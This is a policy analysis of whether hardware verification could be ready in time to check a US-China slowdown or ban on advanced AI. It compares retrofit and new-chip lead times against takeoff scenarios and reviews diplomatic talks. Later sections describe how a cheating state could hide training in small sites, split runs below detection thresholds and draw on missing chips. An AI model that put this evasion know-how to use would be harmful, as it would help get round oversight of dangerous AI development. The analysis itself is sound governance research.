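The timing for new chips probably falls between the two bottom rows, because MIRI's two-year case leaves no time for the chips to spread, and four years is longer than they need to reach 90 percent coverage. If they take two and a half years to spread instead, the CNAS development range puts them in place between January 2031 and mid-2033, which is too late for the medium takeoff and partway through the slow one.

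Whether retrofits would be ready before or during a takeoff depends on which source's estimate is used. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* estimates that tamper-evident devices would take three to eight years. Counting from January 2027, the quickest would arrive halfway through the medium takeoff. The paper concedes that developers could build highly dangerous AI before the hardware is fully deployed, and suggests using tamper-evident retrofits with inspections until tamper-proof chips can replace them.

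### If work starts only when the takeoff does

Governments may wait until the danger is obvious. If work starts on the first day of the takeoff, nothing can be ready beforehand, and hardware arrives in time only if its lead time is shorter than the takeoff:

| Route | Lead time | Fast (1 year) | Medium (2 years) | Slow (4 years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 0.5–1 year | During or after | During | During |
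| Retrofits (MIRI) | 1–3 years | After | During or after | During |
| New chips (MIRI) | 2–5 years | After | After | During or after |
| New chips (CNAS, via Ansari) | 5.5–8 years | After | After | After |

Waiting worsens nine of the 12 cells, and the other three were already "after". The delay is shortest in the fast takeoff, at six months, but that is enough to remove the one chance of having retrofits in time. In the slow takeoff, waiting wastes three years.

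A year's change in any of the three dates in the test has the same effect, so the most uncertain one matters most. For retrofits, that is the end of the takeoff, which varies by five and a half years between the fast and slow cases, while MIRI's lead time varies by two. For new chips, the lead time is just as uncertain, since published figures range from two years to eight. Governments can choose when to start, but they have little influence over the lead time or the end of the takeoff unless they slow AI development.

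### What could shorten the wait

Research can begin before there is an agreement. Amodo reports that on July 28, 2026, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government, in a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", to support work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Amodo builds such tools and would benefit from the funding, but the case for starting early doesn't depend on its view. Scher and Thiergart had already listed work that must begin early, including flexHEGs, data centers that both sides trust, chip tracking, and chips that can only run inference.

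If engineers have finished and tested a retrofit by the time the takeoff starts, and a factory is ready to make it, installing gateway devices at the largest sites would take months, which is quick enough even for the fast takeoff. Equipping every server would take a year or more. Advance research helps much less with new chips. Even if it removed all the development time CNAS estimates, the chips would still need two and a half years to reach 90 percent coverage, which is longer than the medium takeoff.

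Manufacturers could solve that problem by building the feature into new chips but leaving it off until states agree to use it. If all new chips had the dormant feature from January 2029 and the fleet kept growing at its current pace, a government could switch it on in 84 percent of the world's computing power in January 2031, compared with none if chips were built without it. But a feature that nobody uses gets little testing in real data centers, and foreign buyers have good reason to see a dormant control circuit as a backdoor. Manufacturers would also have to accept the feature years before any treaty required it, so a law would probably be needed.

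Governments could also give verifiable chips priority at the factories. The supply chain is narrow enough to make this feasible. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, TSMC dominates the advanced packaging that AI chips need, only three companies make their high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Priority would let manufacturers switch their whole output to the new design at once, although each wafer would still take almost as long to make. If states also froze the size of the fleet, coverage could reach 90 percent in a year and a half instead of two and a half years.

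In an emergency, governments could halt production of chips that lack the feature. The fleet would then stay near the 53 million H100-equivalents projected for the end of 2026, instead of growing to more than 330 million before a new circuit arrived. The halt would mean about two years without new AI chips, which is hard to imagine any government accepting unless it was already very frightened.

### How much would a slowdown help?

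In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for an extra year or two. The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* explains that his proposal would put an independent evaluator with continuing access to the training process inside each AI company, and set checkpoints that apply once a model shows specified dangerous capabilities.

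A slowdown that moves the end of the takeoff by a year allows a lead time one year longer. For work that starts in January 2027, hardware is ready before the takeoff ends if its lead time is less than:

| Takeoff | No slowdown | One extra year | Two extra years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 1.5 years | 2.5 years | 3.5 years |
| Medium | 4 years | 5 years | 6 years |
| Slow | 7 years | 8 years | 9 years |

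In the fast takeoff, one extra year would allow retrofits that take up to two and a half years to be finished in time, and two extra years would be enough for MIRI's entire range for retrofits. Two extra years would also be enough for the faster half of MIRI's range for new chips, although the evidence on chip design makes that half doubtful. On the CNAS figures, new chips would need more than four extra years even if everything went well.

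In the medium takeoff, a one-year slowdown would give new chips enough time to be ready across nearly all of MIRI's range, and a two-year slowdown would give them enough time in the fastest CNAS case, with six months to spare. So the slowdown Amodei wants would make the biggest difference to retrofits if the takeoff is fast and to new chips if it is not.

These gains depend on engineers working throughout the slowdown. If they start a year late because the danger seems to have receded, they lose the extra year.

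Someone would also have to verify the slowdown before the hardware exists. Within one country, evaluators inside the companies could do much of this. Between rival countries, verification would depend for the first year or two on chip counts, seals and powered-down chips, all of which need inspectors. Poe Zhao, an analyst quoted in the Indian Express, says that Chinese regulators can inspect training data and algorithms, but that China's rules give no outside evaluator a continuing role inside a lab. American evaluators would be asking for much more access than those rules provide.

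josefely (2026) argues in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* that one country slowing down alone doesn't work, because of the incentives of the side that doesn't slow down. Scher and Thiergart allow for an exception. If export controls and strong security around model weights preserved a large American lead, the US government could control the most advanced development through domestic rules, at least for a while. The United States would then give up part of its lead to gain an extra year, but wouldn't need Chinese inspectors. However, the lead has to be longer than the slowdown, and nobody can measure the lead very precisely.

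China has its own objection to slowing down. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, so the United States will need threats to get a mutual deal. China could more easily accept a slowdown that lasted only until the hardware was ready, but it would have to believe that the slowdown would end.

### What could lengthen the wait

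Late political decisions are the most likely cause of delay. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* allows an extra year for drafting policies, which would push MIRI's retrofits to between January 2029 and January 2031, after the fast takeoff has ended. The delay may be longer if governments wait for an alarming accident before they act.

The hardware and the decision also depend on each other. In early 2026, the post gave about a 15 percent chance that the United States and China would sign an AI treaty involving such hardware by 2030, but about 30 percent if tamper-evident hardware was available by 2029. Part of that difference must arise because the hardware is more likely to exist if governments already want a treaty. Still, negotiators can hardly promise inspections that nobody knows how to carry out, and companies have little reason to build the devices before a treaty is being negotiated.

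Distrust would add time after the engineering is done, because each side would want to examine the other's devices. If that took a year, MIRI's estimate of one to three years for retrofits would become two to four. No retrofits would then be ready during the fast takeoff, and two extra years would be enough only for those that took three and a half years or less. Joint work in advance could save much of this time. Amodo points to the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear tests at each other's test sites.

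Chips that never enter the regime are harder to deal with, because extra time doesn't help. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China was ordering few of the H200 chips that Washington allows it to buy, because it was trying to build its own chip industry, which he thought was "probably many years behind" (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The larger the share of China's new chips that this industry makes without the verification feature, the smaller the share of chips there that the regime can cover. Export controls reduce the number of chips that verifiers have to find in China, but they also encourage China to make chips whose design no American has examined.

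Chips can also leave the regime through smuggling. The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 into Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Agents inspected the company on site with Singaporean police, and the Justice Department later took over the criminal investigation, which was still going on in November 2026. An investigation that lasts more than two years would outlast, or nearly outlast, both the fast and medium takeoffs.

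### What the United States and China have discussed

The two governments have talked about AI repeatedly since September 2026, but the public accounts of those talks don't mention verifying how either side uses its chips.

Before the September summit, Bessent proposed a channel for the US and China to warn each other about AI incidents that threaten national security. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said that export controls on chips were not part of the proposed talks (Khaama Press, *US Proposes AI Security Hotline With China Ahead of Trump-Xi Summit*). At the summit, the two countries agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general.

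The incident channel was still not working by mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Bessent said the two sides would discuss warnings and share ways of testing advanced AI systems at their next meeting, in Shenzhen. At that meeting, Trump and Xi agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The agreement did not appear in any written statement, and Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI (VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*).

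Sharing test methods comes closest to verification. If one country tests the other's model, it has to know that the model it tested is the one in use. Scher and Thiergart describe how confidential computing could help by having the chip attest that the same code and weights are running during the test and afterwards, without revealing them. They expected simple versions of this soon, but doubted that existing chips were secure enough to withstand attacks by a state. A small joint project of this kind would use existing software and chips, and could show each government how the other reacts to an attested result.

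Inspecting data centers would be a much bigger step. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most that the relationship allows (VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*). Researchers have gone further than the governments. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) draws on precedents to examine the possibilities and limits of cooperation on verification. Its co-authors include the Chinese scholars Lu Chuanying and Wang Dong, which is a welcome change, since the Berkeley workshop found almost no such work in China.

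The table for January 2027 therefore assumes a decision that neither government has come close to announcing. Engineers could start without that decision, but only if companies, foundations or one government acting alone funded the work.

### Could a cheat simply use fewer chips?

Better algorithms reduce the computing power needed to train a given model, so by the time verification hardware is installed everywhere, a state might be able to train a dangerous model in a building small enough to go unnoticed.

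Koopmanschap and Barten ask at what size each method of enforcement stops working, which they call its breaking point. They consider three tasks: stopping violations at monitored sites, keeping new chips from going to unmonitored sites, and finding hidden chips, which is the first to fail.

A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and could fit in a building of 2,000 square meters. It needs large cooling equipment, which would be unusual for a building that size, since only three percent of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower. One program that searches satellite images found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all the smaller ones, of which there were only four.

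Suppose the computing power needed for the banned run falls by a factor of three each year. This rate is an assumption, but it shows how the problem grows while states wait for hardware:

| Date | H100s needed for the same nine-and-a-half-month run | What a site that size looks like from outside |
|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | 10,000 | A small building with unusually large cooling equipment |
| January 2029 | About 1,100 | A building with the kind of chillers found on hospitals and supermarkets |
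| January 2031 | About 120 | One or two 12-meter containers with ordinary air conditioning |

Electricity records become less useful in the same way. The world has somewhere between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Millions of ordinary businesses use about as much power as the smallest of these data centers.

A strict agreement would have this problem from the first day. One draft treaty that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the limit in the example. A hundred H100s could perform 10^24 operations in nine and a half months.

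All of this assumes that the owner isn't trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think that even today, verifiers could not rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. They warn that the figure of 10,000 comes from a single analysis of public data and that intelligence agencies may do better.

One argument that verification hardware would keep its value as algorithms improve is that verifiers have to search for hidden chips only once. If inspectors follow every new chip from the factory to a monitored site, no more can disappear, and inspectors can check a small number of chips at those sites as easily as a large number.

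This reply is right about new chips but doesn't address those already missing, which Koopmanschap and Barten put at roughly a million. That is enough for 100 banned runs at the 2027 requirement, and for about 8,000 at the 2031 requirement if it falls threefold a year. Some of the missing chips will break or be found by then, but far too slowly to offset the falling requirement. The objection is therefore strongest against a plan that waits for perfect hardware before starting to count chips. A chip register and factory inspections need no new circuits, and each year without them adds to the number of chips that verifiers would later have to find.

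Koopmanschap and Barten suggest studying limits on research, which could slow the fall in the computing power needed. Such limits would be hard to verify, since a researcher can think of a better algorithm almost anywhere.

### Would covering the largest sites be enough?

The opposite objection is that the comparison assumes more coverage than states would need. Developers train the most advanced models in a few enormous data centers, so states could put devices there first and ignore the rest. By the earlier estimates, a few hundred technicians might cover nearly half of the world's computing power within months once the devices existed. If that coverage were enough, retrofits could be finished in time even for the fast takeoff.

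Scher and Thiergart point out that the largest runs happen in a few places only because nobody forbids them. Under a ban, a cheater would split the work between smaller sites, with perhaps 5,000 chips each. Covering only the largest sites would stop companies and governments that compete openly, but not a state willing to cheat in secret.

Partial coverage is much better suited to a slowdown in AI development than to a ban. A hidden project with 100,000 H100-equivalents would have about 0.2 percent of the world's computing power projected for the end of 2026. If the agreement let the covered sites use a tenth of that power for approved research, they would have around 50 times as much as the hidden project, and would probably stay ahead unless it stole their results. If the agreement stopped all advanced development, the hidden project would have no competition and could take as long as it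 needed.

States could strengthen it with the caps on link speed mentioned earlier, which Scher and Thiergart consider especially promising. For example, chips in a group of 128 could keep fast links to each other, while the group's link to everything else would be fast enough for a chatbot's answers but too slow for training updates. Technicians could probably set this up with small changes to existing equipment, and inspectors would not need to see the operator's code.

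But even in a slowdown, verifiers would have to cover more sites over time. At the assumed rate of progress, a run that needs 100,000 chips in January 2027 would need about 11,000 two years later. If verifiers began with sites above 100,000 chips, they would by then have to cover sites with about 11,000, and there are many more of those.
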